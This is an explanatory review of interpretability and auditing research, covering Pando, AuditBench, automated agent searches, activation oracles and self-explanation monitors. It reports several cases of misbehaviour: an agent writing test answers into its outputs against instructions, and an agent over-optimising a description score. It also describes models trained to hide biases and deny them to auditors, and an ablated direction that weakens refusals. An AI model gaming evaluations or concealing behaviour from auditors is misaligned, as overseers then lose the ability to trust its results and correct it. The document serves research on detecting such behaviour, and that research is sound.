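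The results for tree voting, which uses no internal signals, also cast doubt on how much an observer needs them. With false explanations, tree voting scored 78.5 per cent, practically the same as RelP's 78.7, though RelP led by 2.6 points without explanations and by 3.1 with true ones. Some of RelP's benefit may therefore come from helping GPT-5.1 with a search that a simple program does better. But RelP identified the fields more accurately, with an F1 of 78.4 against 68.0 on models without explanations. The two could also be combined by having tree voting give more weight to trees that use fields with high RelP scores.

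The main comparison in *Pando* doesn't include attention weights or trained probes, and most probes would need far more than ten labelled examples anyway. The poor results of the logit lens and SAEs are therefore not evidence against probes for same-input prediction.

### Auditing with more freedom

An auditor of a real model can usually ask it many questions but may not know what kind of behaviour to look for. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested tools in this situation. They trained 56 copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model than Gemma-2-2B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users who are wrong or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

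Half of the models learned their behaviour from sample conversations, and half from synthetic documents describing a model that behaves this way. Before they were trained to conceal it, the models trained on conversations confessed on about 9 per cent of test prompts, while those trained on documents confessed on about 51 per cent. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained all of them not to confess, some by imitating denials and others with KTO, a training method that in this case also used confessions as negative examples.

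The auditor is an AI agent that can always chat with the model and, depending on the test, has one additional tool. At the end, it submits up to ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeds if any of them is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

The most effective tools use a helper model to write 20 or 100 varied prompts and return all the responses at once, without using the model's internals. In the first published results, two tools of this kind had success rates above 50 per cent, compared with about 37 per cent for chatting alone. Sheshadri and colleagues later had to retrain the affected KTO models and repeat all the experiments because of a data error, but these tools remained the most effective.

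Internal tools helped on some models. One model had learned from documents to be sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific legislation, and had learned to conceal this by imitating denials. On this model, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs without an extra tool and in 8 with SAE features. The features pointed to AI governance, so the agent asked about AI policy until the bias showed. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about hidden states, raised the number to 14. But two of the tools that use only prompts and responses each raised it to 15.

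None of the internal tools helped the agent detect Contextual Optimism, in which the model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaves normally with everyone else. A tool that makes the model write the user's messages exposed the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. In these messages, the users claimed to work at Anthropic, so the agent tested different affiliations and noticed that the model's feedback changed. The SAE, logit lens and oracle tools always use the same 50 prompts. If none of these prompts triggers the behaviour, the recorded internals may contain little evidence of it.

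How useful a tool was also depended on how the model had learned its behaviour. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on models trained with documents and imitated denials, but in 22.2 per cent on models trained with conversations and KTO. On the conversation-and-KTO models, nine of the twelve tools did worse than chatting alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. Pando's models all learned their rules by fine-tuning on labelled examples, so its ranking of tools might also change with another training method.

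### From evidence to a conclusion

A tool can provide good evidence without helping the agent reach the right answer, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the *tool-to-agent gap*. Some tools did well when tested without the agent but didn't improve its success rate. In one of these tests, a language model is given all of a tool's outputs and makes ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. In another, a language model is told the hidden behaviour and judges whether each output is strong evidence for it.

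One reason is that agents don't use the tools enough. Text completion, for example, makes the model continue a raw piece of text outside the chat format. When a helper model supplied many different texts, this reliably exposed some of the behaviours that models had learned from documents. When the agent had to supply the texts itself, it found those behaviours in only about 15 per cent of runs. The agent never used this basic version in two thirds of the runs where it was available.

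Tools can also distract the agent. Petri, an automated auditing program, provides summaries of conversations with the model. Agents that read these summaries asked the model about a third as many questions as agents without the tool, and half of these agents used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. On the models that were easiest to audit, access to Petri lowered the success rate by 5 points. A tool that adds an "honesty" vector to the model's hidden states lowered it by 11 points, because the altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

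Agents can misinterpret evidence even when it points to the right behaviour. One model was trained to hard-code test cases, writing programs that only return the expected answers. SAE features pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked general coding questions and missed the behaviour. Agents also misinterpreted Petri's summaries, which don't use internal signals. The summaries described a model that became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and agents mistook this for sycophancy.

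Some of the gap comes from how Sheshadri and colleagues measure evidence. A judge given the hidden behaviour can easily identify a feature about programming formats as relevant, while the agent has to choose among countless possible behaviours. They designed the test this way to separate the quality of a tool's output from the difficulty of guessing the behaviour, but a tool can therefore pass without making the behaviour easy to find.

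*Pando* finds a milder version of this gap. RelP raises field F1 by 16.8 points but accuracy by only 4.7, partly because GPT-5.1 doesn't use all the relevant fields and partly because the fields don't determine the rest of the rule. The evidence itself seems to be missing from the SAE methods, since their field scores are no better than chance. But those scores depend on the descriptions, which may have lost some of the information before it reached GPT-5.1.

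### Unequal budgets

The tools in *AuditBench* have very different query budgets, so it's hard to tell whether a tool does better because of what it measures or because it can explore more inputs. The results therefore don't show that prompts and responses contain more information than internals. The SAE, logit lens and oracle tools read 50 fixed prompts. Each call to one of the best black-box tools returns up to 100 responses, and the agent can steer the prompts with a hint. More conversations don't guarantee success, since Petri does poorly even though it holds about 318 conversations of up to 15 turns with each model and shows the agent the 50 most suspicious.

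*Pando* removes this inequality by giving every method the same ten inputs. That is better for comparing signals, but it gives internal tools an advantage they might not have in practice, because they can extract more information from each input and black-box methods can't compensate by making more queries. Zhong and colleagues see letting the observer choose its inputs as a natural next step.

Some methods also need access to a reference model, which neither comparison of tools counts as a resource. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tests two such methods on the *AuditBench* models, both of which compare a fine-tuned model with its reference. One method isolates the dominant direction in the weight changes, and the other looks for tokens that have become more likely than they were in the reference model. A fair comparison should count access to a suitable reference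 model as part of the budget.

The two benchmarks agree more than their headline results suggest. Both found that SAE features and the logit lens help little on average. *AuditBench* did not test gradient attribution, the only type of internal signal that consistently helped in *Pando*. It isn't obvious how to add it, because it needs a defined output, such as yes minus no, and an auditor who doesn't yet know which behaviour to look for would first have to choose that output.

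## Letting an AI agent search for better signals

Researchers designed every method in the comparisons above by hand and didn't try many of the possible variants. For example, RelP scores might help more when combined with the model's own explanations, or with better instructions for GPT-5.1. Zhong and colleagues therefore let an AI coding agent search for improvements. The agent gained one or two points of accuracy over RelP, mostly by making better use of the known decisions and the RelP scores. It also tried many other internal signals, but none helped.

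### How an automated search works

An *automated search* is a loop in which an agent changes a prediction method, tests the new version and decides whether to keep it. *AGENTIC-IMODELS* (Singh, Tan et al., 2026) describes a simple version. The agent may edit only one Python file. It makes a change, runs the tests, checks whether the scores improved, saves the code and results, and starts again. It uses a table of everything it has tried as its memory. The agent is told not to stop and ask whether to go on, and if it stops anyway, it automatically receives the message "Continue."

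The agent sees its score on a *development set* of test cases after every change. These scores gradually become too optimistic, because the agent keeps changes that happen to suit those cases along with changes that help in general. A search therefore also needs a *holdout*, a separate set of cases whose results are not used to choose changes.

The agent also needs a rule for deciding which changes to keep. Keeping any version that beats the current best works only if the score is precise enough to detect the improvement a single change is likely to bring.

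### The search on the car models

Zhong and colleagues had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, search for better signals. It produced 78 variants in about 25.5 hours, at a cost of about $600 in API credits, or roughly $8 each. At first, it could edit the code that reads the model's internals on the ten known cars and turns them into text for GPT-5.1. Later, they let it edit the surrounding library too, including GPT-5.1's instructions. Each variant's score was accuracy on the other 90 decisions, as in the main comparison.

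The agent had three tests, all on car models without trained explanations. The quick test used 4 models and took about 4 minutes, and the slower one used 40 models and took about 35 minutes. The third was a holdout test on 66 models that the agent hadn't used. The agent ran the holdout test after 35 experiments and again at the end, but didn't use the results to choose changes.

The agent proposed changing individual fields of the known cars and running the model on the altered versions. Zhong and colleagues refused because the search allowed no new or modified inputs. Running the model on any altered car would also have exceeded the query budget of ten decisions.

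### What the agent kept

The starting version already combined plain gradients with prefilled explanations, the model's continuations of "yes, because" or "no, because". Zhong and colleagues list these milestones:

| Time | Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Plain gradients and prefilled explanations | 78.0% accuracy |
| 5 min | RelP instead of plain gradients | +0.8 points |
| 52 min | Comparison of field values in approved and rejected cars | +0.7 points |
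| 3 h 44 min | Candidate rules | First version to beat RelP alone on the 40 models |
| 7 h 21 min | Five-step instructions for GPT-5.1 | Not given |
| 7 h 56 min | Instruction to start with a simple rule | +0.6 points |
| 14 h 41 min | Top field written into the prefilled sentence if its score is clearly highest | Not given |
| 21 h 21 min | Only the top four fields for each car, and shorter continuations | Not given |
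| 25 h 32 min | Bug fix | None on the 40 models; final accuracy 83.4% |

RelP was the only new internal signal in this list, and it was new only to the starting version.

A small program generates the candidate rules by finding, for each of the five fields with the highest RelP scores, the single test that best separates the approved cars from the rejected ones. For a numerical field, it tries every threshold halfway between neighbouring values. For the model that decides by fuel economy alone, the program's first suggestion was the 32 mpg rule that GPT-5.1 adopted. Its second, to approve cars from 2009 or earlier, matched the model's decisions on only eight of the ten known cars. Like tree voting, the program derives its rules from the known decisions, and RelP only determines which fields it tests.

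Single-field rules are less useful when fields interact. For the model that used colour, horsepower and drivetrain, the best candidate rules were a horsepower of at least 438 and a year no later than 2004, each right on eight of the ten cars. Drivetrain had the highest RelP score but was not among the four candidates.

The new instructions told GPT-5.1 to identify the important fields, find thresholds, write a rule, check it against all ten examples and output only the rule. They also told it to start with one or two fields and add more only if necessary. Zhong and colleagues think this preference for fewer fields is why GPT-5.1 left horsepower out of its rule for the three-field model, even though the candidate rules included it. Instructions that raise the average score can still make results worse when the rule is complex.

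The comparison of approved and rejected cars supposedly added 0.7 points, but this seems to have been a false success. The comparison doesn't appear in the prompts that Zhong and colleagues print from the final version, or in their list of differences between the first and final versions, so the agent probably removed it later.

### What the agent discarded

The agent discarded more than 45 variants, including ones that used SAE features (chosen by strength, rarity or gradients), attention weights, hidden states, the logit lens and probing classifiers. It also tried the backward lens, which translates gradients into words, as well as several continuations per car and many wordings of the prompt.

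The agent did most of its work on other internal signals in a single 4.5-hour stretch. This began after 10.5 hours and 49 experiments, when Zhong and colleagues encouraged it to try "ground-breaking ideas from first principle". It tried SAE features, attention weights, hidden states and probing classifiers, and all of them lowered performance.

This is weak evidence against these signals. At its average pace, the search could try about 14 variants in 4.5 hours, or three or four per kind of signal. Zhong and colleagues don't give the scores of the discarded variants or explain how each one worked. The probing classifiers were especially unlikely to succeed with only ten labelled examples per model.

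The agent was also adding these signals to a prompt it had already tuned for RelP. A signal could be useful on its own and still add nothing to RelP, or it could hurt GPT-5.1's performance because its format was unsuitable. Someone developing the signal separately might spend hours on its format before comparing it with RelP. A search that discards whatever lowers the score will rarely spend that long on a new signal.

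### The final scores

Zhong and colleagues then tested the final version on models outside the scenario it was developed for. The scores are percentages with 90 per cent confidence intervals:

| Models | Accuracy, RelP | Accuracy, final version | Field F1, RelP | Field F1, final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, no explanations | 80.7 ± 3.7 | 82.7 ± 3.3 | 80.1 ± 4.7 | 85.0 ± 3.4 |
| Films and policy violations, no explanations | 79.2 ± 2.5 | 80.6 ± 2.5 | 77.5 ± 3.4 | 80.5 ± 3.1 |
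| All three scenarios, false explanations | 78.7 ± 2.1 | 79.5 ± 2.1 | 75.6 ± 3.1 | 77.5 ± 2.9 |

The accuracy gains are 2.0, 1.4 and 0.8 points. With 90 decisions per model, even the largest is only about two more correct predictions. Zhong and colleagues describe the field F1 gains of 3 to 5 points as more robust, but the gain with false explanations was only 1.9 points. The intervals overlap in every row, for both accuracy and F1. Comparing the two methods model by model would be more precise, because it would remove the differences in how hard the rules are, but Zhong and colleagues don't report that comparison.

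Still, the final version is probably slightly better than RelP alone, since it scored higher in all six comparisons, including those on scenarios the agent never worked on. The gain was smallest with false explanations, perhaps because the final version still passes the model's own explanations to GPT-5.1 and tells it to use them to find thresholds. The agent developed the method only on models without trained explanations, so it couldn't have detected this weakness from its scores.

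We can't tell how much of the final accuracy depends on internal signals, because the final version also has better instructions and a program that suggests rules, and the examples-only baseline has neither. A fair baseline would get the same instructions and candidate rules for all ten fields, without any RelP scores. Tree voting, which uses no internal signals, scores 76.2 per cent on the car models, about 77.6 on films and policy violations, and 78.5 with false explanations. The final version scores 6.5, 3 and 1 points higher, respectively.

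### Noise, starting points and human help

The agent noticed how unreliable the quick test was. The same code scored 83.5 per cent in one run and 77.3 in another, because GPT-5.1 doesn't always write the same rule. The score is an average over only four models, so one badly wrong rule can cause such a difference. If accuracy on one model falls from 97 to 72 per cent, the average falls by more than 6 points.

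These two scores imply a standard deviation of very roughly 6.2/√2 ≈ 4.4 points. Using 40 models instead of 4 should reduce it to

4.4 × √(4/40) ≈ 1.4 points

That is still about twice as large as the reported gains of 0.6 to 0.8 points. The agent switched to the larger test and eventually ran it several times per variant, which reduces the noise further. But the first gain came five minutes into the search, when the agent had only had time for the quick test, so the 0.8 points credited to RelP there are almost meaningless. The main comparison provides much better evidence that RelP helps.

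Trying many variants makes the problem worse. If 78 equally good variants have scores that vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best score will on average be nearly 5 points above their true accuracy. The scores on other scenarios are therefore more convincing than the rise from 78.0 to 83.4 per cent during the search. Zhong and colleagues report 83.4 ± 0.5, but this narrow interval seems to cover only repeated runs on the same 40 models. For the car models in the final comparison, the interval is ± 3.3.

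Zhong and colleagues started the search from gradients and prefilled explanations because both had done well in the main comparison. The search therefore doesn't show that an agent could have discovered the value of gradients by itself.

The agent also had some human help. Zhong and colleagues sent it 22 inputs, of which 15 dealt with setup and keeping the process running. Three contained code or confirmed a bug fix, one was the refusal to allow altered cars, and three were suggestions about research direction. None of them proposed any of the changes that the agent kept. But after 21 experiments with small changes and little progress, Zhong and colleagues told the agent to "try more radical approaches", and it then came up with the candidate rules. They had also rewritten the test code to run five times faster from the 22nd experiment on, so the suggestion may not be the only reason for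 the progress.

Zhong and colleagues report only one search, and another might have ended differently. Singh and colleagues ran their search nine times. Three of those runs used the same agent and settings with slightly different prompts, and their results varied about as much as results from different agents.

### When the agent games the score

The search by Singh and colleagues shows more clearly how an agent can raise its score without improving the method. Its aim was to invent statistical models for tables of data that are both accurate and easy for a language model to understand, so it didn't involve a language model's internals. To measure understanding, Singh and colleagues gave GPT-4o a printed description of a fitted model and asked it questions about the model's behaviour. For example, if the description is

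y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01

and the question is what the model predicts when x₀ is 2 and the other inputs are 0, the answer is 5.97. There were 43 development tests of this kind and 157 held-out ones.

Some of the invented models did well on the development tests but much worse on the held-out ones. Singh and colleagues inspected these models and found that the agent had often written the answers to the development tests into the printed descriptions, even though the instructions explicitly forbade it. The problem was worst with OpenAI's Codex at its highest reasoning effort.

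Most of the invented models did not depend on such tricks. One of them, HingeEBM, passed 71 per cent of the held-out tests, but TabPFN, an existing model that was only slightly more accurate, passed 17 per cent. Singh and colleagues also gave ten of the new models to AI agents as tools for data analysis. GPT-4o's ratings of the analyses rose by 7.9 per cent for the strongest agent and 72.5 per cent for the weakest. Recommending existing packages to the agents changed the ratings by at most 3.4 per cent.

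These gains are much larger than those in *Pando*, but the task was also easier. Singh and colleagues' agent could redesign a model to make it more understandable. In *Pando*, the language model was fixed, and the agent could only change how GPT-5.1 learned about it.

An agent can also game a score without cheating. Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent to describe SAE features of Gemma-2-2B. It could generate test sentences, change a feature while the model was writing, and score its own descriptions with tests such as detection and fuzzing. On one feature, it investigated for five rounds and then rephrased its description 45 times for a 2 per cent gain in score. It rarely used the tool for changing features, because knowing a feature's effect on the output doesn't improve the score. A short script that tried several strategies and picked the highest-scoring description beat the agent.

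The scores seem to have been the problem. Human experts described the same features, including edge cases and effects on the output, and their descriptions scored much worse than the agent's. For one feature, the description "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5 per cent on detection. An expert's more complete description, which included "thus far" and "to date", scored 59 per cent, so an agent that optimises this score will learn to leave out true details.

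Accuracy on held-out decisions is harder to game in this way, because a rule that leaves out something important will make wrong predictions. This is one of the main advantages of making prediction the goal of a search.

### Do agents beat simpler methods?

Other interpretability agents investigate a given feature or component instead of searching for a better prediction method. The evidence that they outperform simpler methods is weak. Parkhamchuk and Payne compared their agent with Delphi, a fixed program that describes features much as Paulo and colleagues' pipeline does. On 27 features, Delphi scored 83.8 per cent on average, the agent 81.6 and human experts 67.6. The agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, thousands of times as much as Paulo and colleagues' pipeline.

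The agent did correct some individual errors. For example, Delphi had described one feature as responding to the word "on", but the agent recognised that it responded to nouns related to television. Parkhamchuk and Payne had judged 19 of 50 Delphi descriptions inadequate, so there was room for improvement, but the average score didn't reflect it.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, report better results for the InterpAgent system. It starts with a description of a feature written in one attempt, then tests and revises it up to four times. Seven measures determine which version is best. A revised version came first for 63.5 per cent of features with GPT-4o mini, 79.2 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83.3 per cent with Claude 4 Sonnet.

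However, there are up to four revised versions and only one original. If all five were equally good, a revised version would come first 80 per cent of the time. The results for Gemini and Claude are therefore close to chance, and with GPT-4o mini, the original won almost twice as often as it would by chance. To show that revising helps, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando would have to compare the original with a single revised version, chosen without looking at the scores used in the comparison.

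InterpAgent can also look for features that distinguish two groups of prompts, which is closer to a search for signals. In one demonstration, it found a direction associated with requests about explosives. Subtracting this direction from the hidden states of Gemma-2-2B made the model less likely to refuse such a request, but it still refused an unrelated illicit request and answered a harmless one normally. The direction evidently affects whether the model refuses, at least on the prompt shown, but Marin-Llobet and Ferrando didn't test whether it predicts refusals on new prompts.

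*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of Claude Opus 4.1 as an agent that explains the components of known circuits. For each attention head or feed-forward block, the agent chose its own experiments with the logit lens, activation patching and attention weights. It made 6,382 tool calls, an average of 14.2 per component. GPT-5 then judged whether the agent's explanations matched those that human researchers had published for six tasks. The same model did about as well when it interpreted a fixed set of results in a single pass.

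Matching published explanations is a flawed test, though, because the agent can lose points for a correct answer when the published one is wrong. One published analysis describes a head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. The agent's experiments didn't consistently support this, and when Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 other texts, the previous token got the most attention only 42 per cent of the time.

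It can also gain points without doing any research. Claude could list the attention heads of one well-known circuit, with their layers, numbers and functions, before running a single experiment. To find out whether it relied on this knowledge, Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with randomly shuffled ones:

result shown = (1 − α) × true result + α × shuffled result

Accuracy fell substantially only when the noise level α was above 0.7. Claude must have used the results to some extent, or its accuracy would not have fallen. At lower noise levels, it may have recognised the pattern despite the noise or filled the gaps from memory.

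*Pando* largely avoids this problem because its rules are random and Claude can't have read about them. Haklay and colleagues instead propose a score that doesn't require the true explanation. If two attention heads have the same function, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output, so they use such swaps to score how well an agent groups a circuit's heads, from −1 (worst) to 1 (best). The researchers' own groupings scored 0.02 to 0.21 on five tasks, and random groupings scored −0.28 to −0.18. The agent averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, and the one-shot baseline between −0.09 and 0.02, so letting the agent design its own experiments made little difference by this measure too.

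## Whether larger gains need a new kind of signal

The automated search on the *Pando* models gained a point or two over RelP and found no other useful signal. Zhong and colleagues conclude that larger gains may require "substantially new methods". Their argument runs as follows:

1. The coding agent tried the known internal signals.
2. None of them improved on RelP.
3. Better instructions, candidate rules and formatting added little.
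4. Larger gains may therefore need something substantially new.

The claim that engineering added little rests on comparing two steps. Replacing plain gradients with RelP raised accuracy by 3.9 points on the car models, 0.8 on films and policy violations, and 1.1 on models with false explanations. The whole search then added between 0.8 and 2.0 points. Changing the signal therefore helped about as much as improving everything around it, and both gains were small.

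The claim that no other signal works is weaker, because the agent made only a few attempts with each. The conclusion also covers more than new signals, since a better observer or a better choice of inputs would count as a new method too. The search might have stalled because of the observer, the inputs, or the small number of known decisions.

### Ten decisions are very few

Ten cars leave at least six of the 16 end points of a four-field rule unseen, and usually eight or nine if the cars are random. By the earlier calculation, even an observer who knows every field and threshold but guesses at the unseen end points can then be right only about 74 per cent of the time. Knowing that half of the end points are approvals raises this limit to roughly 79 per cent. For example, if five of eight known end points are approvals, only three of the other eight can be, so the observer does better to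 guess no for those.

With RelP, GPT-5.1 scored 60.8 per cent on these rules. A perfect version of what RelP already does, combined with the right thresholds, could therefore raise the score by as much as 18 points. An observer would need a different kind of signal only for gains beyond that, one that reveals decisions at end points that none of the known cars reach.

Ten decisions are also too few to train a probe on Gemma-2-2B's hidden states, which have 2,304 entries. Even classifiers with far fewer weights do poorly with so little data. Zhong and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the ten known examples. On models without explanations, it scored 63.5 per cent, slightly below the 64.3 per cent from copying the most similar example.

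More labels wouldn't make probes competitive on this task. Probes often need hundreds of labeled decisions, and an observer with that many could probably fit the decision tree directly, without using the model's internals. A method trained to read hidden states would help only if it could be trained on other models or tasks and then work on a new model with few labels. Several newer methods attempt this.

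### A signal that the observer didn't use

For the car model that used drivetrain, horsepower and colour, GPT-5.1 proposed that the model approves white cars with front-wheel drive and rejects all others. It left out horsepower, even though horsepower had the second-highest average RelP score. Zhong and colleagues print the scores for five of the ten known cars, and horsepower ranked first on two of them and second on the other three.

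This rule was right on 75 per cent of the held-out decisions, and a count of end points suggests why. Three fields give eight end points, each covering about an eighth of the cars. Yes and no decisions are balanced, which implies that four end points are approvals. GPT-5.1's rule approves at only two, the white front-wheel-drive cars with low and with high horsepower. If the model approves at those two and at two others, the rule is wrong at two of the eight end points, which gives 75 per cent accuracy. Including horsepower could have recovered some of the missing 25 points, but only where the known cars happened to show what the model does.

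Omissions like this were common. For rules with three fields, 86 per cent of the fields that GPT-5.1 named with RelP's help were correct, but it found only 61 per cent of the fields in the rule. An observer that made better use of the same scores could find many more.

### Inputs that the observer couldn't choose

During the search, Zhong and colleagues didn't let the agent edit the known cars. Such edits could reveal a lot when the rule is simple. If a model decides by fuel economy alone, and fuel economy is a whole number from 10 to 60 mpg, there are 50 possible thresholds. Each well-chosen edit halves the number that remain, so six edits are enough to find the exact threshold. The ten random cars in the earlier fuel-economy example only narrowed it to between 30 and 35.

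Edits are less informative for complex rules. In a tree with 16 end points, eight of them approvals, changing one relevant field moves the car to another end point, whose answer differs with a probability of

8/15 ≈ 0.53

Almost half of such edits would leave the decision unchanged even though the field matters. Testing all ten fields of one car would also take eleven queries, one more than the budget allows. Edits therefore can't fully replace an internal signal here, but they could work well together with one. RelP scores from the first few cars could narrow down the fields, and the observer could spend the remaining queries on combinations it hasn't seen. Once the fields and thresholds are known, 16 chosen cars cover every end point, whereas random cars would take

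16 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/16) ≈ 54

on average. Zhong and colleagues expect adaptive queries to help most with deeper trees, because random inputs often miss the informative branches. They haven't tested this yet.

Experiments by Karvonen and colleagues show how much an agent can learn by editing prompts. For each unexpected behaviour, an agent tested 5 to 15 edits and measured how often the behaviour occurred after each one. A complete investigation cost about $1 to $2 in API calls. When they tested interpretability tools, however, they barred the predictor from changing the prompt or the internals, because such changes could have let it measure the answer it was supposed to predict. *Pando* could allow edits without this problem if every edited car counted towards the ten queries and none appeared in the test. Any new signal would then have to outperform a black-box observer that chooses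 its own inputs.

### New sources and new readouts

A new method may record a quantity that nobody had used before (a new *source*), extract more from a quantity that others already record (a new *readout*), or succeed because of more training data.

Methods that look very different can share a source. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, model a hidden state as a sum of pairs, each combining a piece of content with its role:

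h ≈ W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

For a car, one f could stand for "black" and the matching r for "colour". The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the other, and W and b convert the result into a hidden state. Zhang and McCoy fitted this formula to several models and used it to construct versions of linear probes, sparse autoencoders and activation patching that worked about as well as the standard ones.

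If this is right, the failures of SAE features, the logit lens and probing classifiers in the search aren't independent evidence that known signals can't produce larger gains, because all three methods use the same hidden states. The formula has had only simple tests so far, such as sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", where it explained over 60 per cent of the variation in the hidden states of three language models. The formula also describes what a sentence contains, so a better account of a car description's content won't necessarily show which parts the model uses.

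### Language models that read hidden states

*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) introduced the activation oracles that auditing agents later used in *AuditBench*. An oracle is typically an adapted copy of the model under study. It receives recorded hidden states and a question about them, such as "What is the secret word?" The method adds the recorded states to the oracle's own hidden states after an early layer. The oracle is trained to answer questions about hidden states, perform yes-or-no classification, and predict the text before or after the tokens whose states were recorded.

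According to the announcement of *Activation Oracles*, oracles beat every other method on two of three tests that involved extracting secrets from models trained to keep them. On the third, they beat every other white-box method but lost to a black-box method. The oracles were trained only on the original model but also worked on its fine-tuned copies, as they would have to in *Pando*.

The main doubt about these results is *text inversion*. A hidden state contains a lot of information about nearby words, so an oracle may reconstruct the text and answer from that, as any reader of the text could. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* describes several failures. In one, the oracle couldn't identify what confused the model about a logic puzzle that lacked a key piece of information. In another, on topics that Chinese models censor, the oracle mostly answered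 from its own knowledge.

Text inversion can't explain every result, though. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied a related reader to three copies of a model, each trained to hint at a different secret word. The reader gave a different answer for each copy, even though all three received the same text. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) argues that such fine-tuned secrets are the only area where a white-box monitor can outperform one that reads the transcript. The rules in *Pando* are secrets of this kind, so a reader of hidden states should have something to find. But a rule may be harder to read than a secret word, because it relates several fields to a decision and the model may never represent the whole rule on any one input.

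Better training makes oracles more useful, though not clearly better than simpler methods. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-8B oracles why the model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. The original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 when given the hidden state of only the last token, and 2.10 when given the last 50 tokens. The higher score beat that of Qwen3-8B itself, which answered the same question from the full text. They also improved the training data and gave the oracle several layers at once, and the overall score rose from 0.244 to 0.435, on a scale where chance is 0. But oracles trained further on narrow tasks consistently failed to beat simple linear probes.

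Karvonen and colleagues' test with edited prompts is closer to held-out prediction. A predictor saw a transcript and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if it moved the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if it moved the frequency by at most 15. The predictor could make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a set of SAE features or a natural language autoencoder. None of the three tools improved predictions over the transcript alone, for either target model or any of the three families of predictor. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool, but this didn't help either.

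The tools changed the predictor's answers, but the effects cancelled out. Sometimes the tools revealed a useful fact, such as an association the model had memorised, and sometimes they misled the predictor. These behaviours arose in ordinary use, whereas the successes with secrets came from narrowly fine-tuned models.

### Whether the information is there at all

A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) is a pair of language models. One describes a hidden state in English, the other tries to rebuild it from the description, and both train to make the rebuilt version as accurate as possible. This training needs no labelled questions and should reward informative descriptions. But a description can identify a hidden state without explaining it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* cites a similar system whose descriptions picked out the right hidden state from 1,000 candidates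 95.7 per cent of the time, though linear probes still classified the same hidden states better.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested whether an NLA's descriptions can reveal things the model can't report. Qwen3-8B had to guess the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, it was more accurate when it read the descriptions than when it read the text. However, Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, so a black-box observer with a stronger reader would have done better.

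The other main test concerns decisions. Qwen3-8B was given 31 multiple-choice questions, with a black square marking the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. When Qwen3-8B got the last question wrong, a judge used the NLA's description to decide whether the square had misled the model. The square counted as misleading if Qwen3-8B changed its choice when the square was removed.

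Scores on this test rose during the first 100 training steps and then stayed flat. They also didn't improve when Bazzani and Mossing gave the NLA a summary of earlier tokens and 28 layers instead of one, although most other scores did. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that hidden states may carry little information about what the model would have done on a different input, and that NLAs already report the information that is there. If so, better methods of reading hidden states won't improve held-out prediction much, and larger gains will need a new source of information.

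It is too early to accept this conclusion. Bazzani and Mossing point out that information can also be present in the hidden state but missing from the descriptions, because it doesn't help to rebuild that state. On mathematics problems, for instance, the descriptions became less informative about the method of calculation late in training, even while the rebuilt hidden states kept getting more accurate. RelP is another reason for doubt, because it starts from recordings of a single run and provides some information about other inputs. But it uses gradients as well as hidden states, and hidden states alone may not contain enough information even though the two together do.

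### Models trained to explain themselves

Another approach is to train a model to answer questions about its own processing. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used the results of existing interpretability methods as training data. The models learned to describe what activates an SAE feature, predict how activation patching changes the output, and predict how removing part of the prompt changes an answer. The last task is the closest to predicting decisions.

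A judge compared each new description of a Llama-3.1-8B SAE feature with an existing one. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100 on its own features. On the same features, Qwen3-8B scored 70.3 and Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9, despite being much larger. Copying the description of the most similar feature in the training data scored 58.5.

Li and colleagues interpret this as evidence of *privileged access*, meaning that a model can explain its own internals better than other models can. But when they first trained a mapping from the small model's hidden states to the large one's, the large model's score rose to 74.1, so much of the small model's advantage on this task may come from receiving vectors in a familiar format. The small model kept a larger lead on complete hidden states, scoring 49.7 against the large model's 33.8 on a different measure.

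*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) applies the idea to monitoring. Besides the user and the assistant, it adds a third role, the observer, which runs on the same weights as the assistant and can draw on all its hidden states. The observer first learned to predict facts about the assistant's next response, and to explain responses that followed a hidden instruction, such as to speak like a pirate. Later tests checked, for example, whether the assistant had shifted a moral judgement towards the user's opinion, or had claimed to run code that it never ran. These are average AUROCs for Qwen3.6-27B:

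| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Same training without a separate observer role | 0.877 |
| Training the assistant to be honest | 0.864 |
| Stronger outside model that reads the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the assistant | 0.776 |
| Inkling-Small, trained on the observer's data | 0.684 |
| Nemotron 3 Super, trained on the observer's data | 0.647 |

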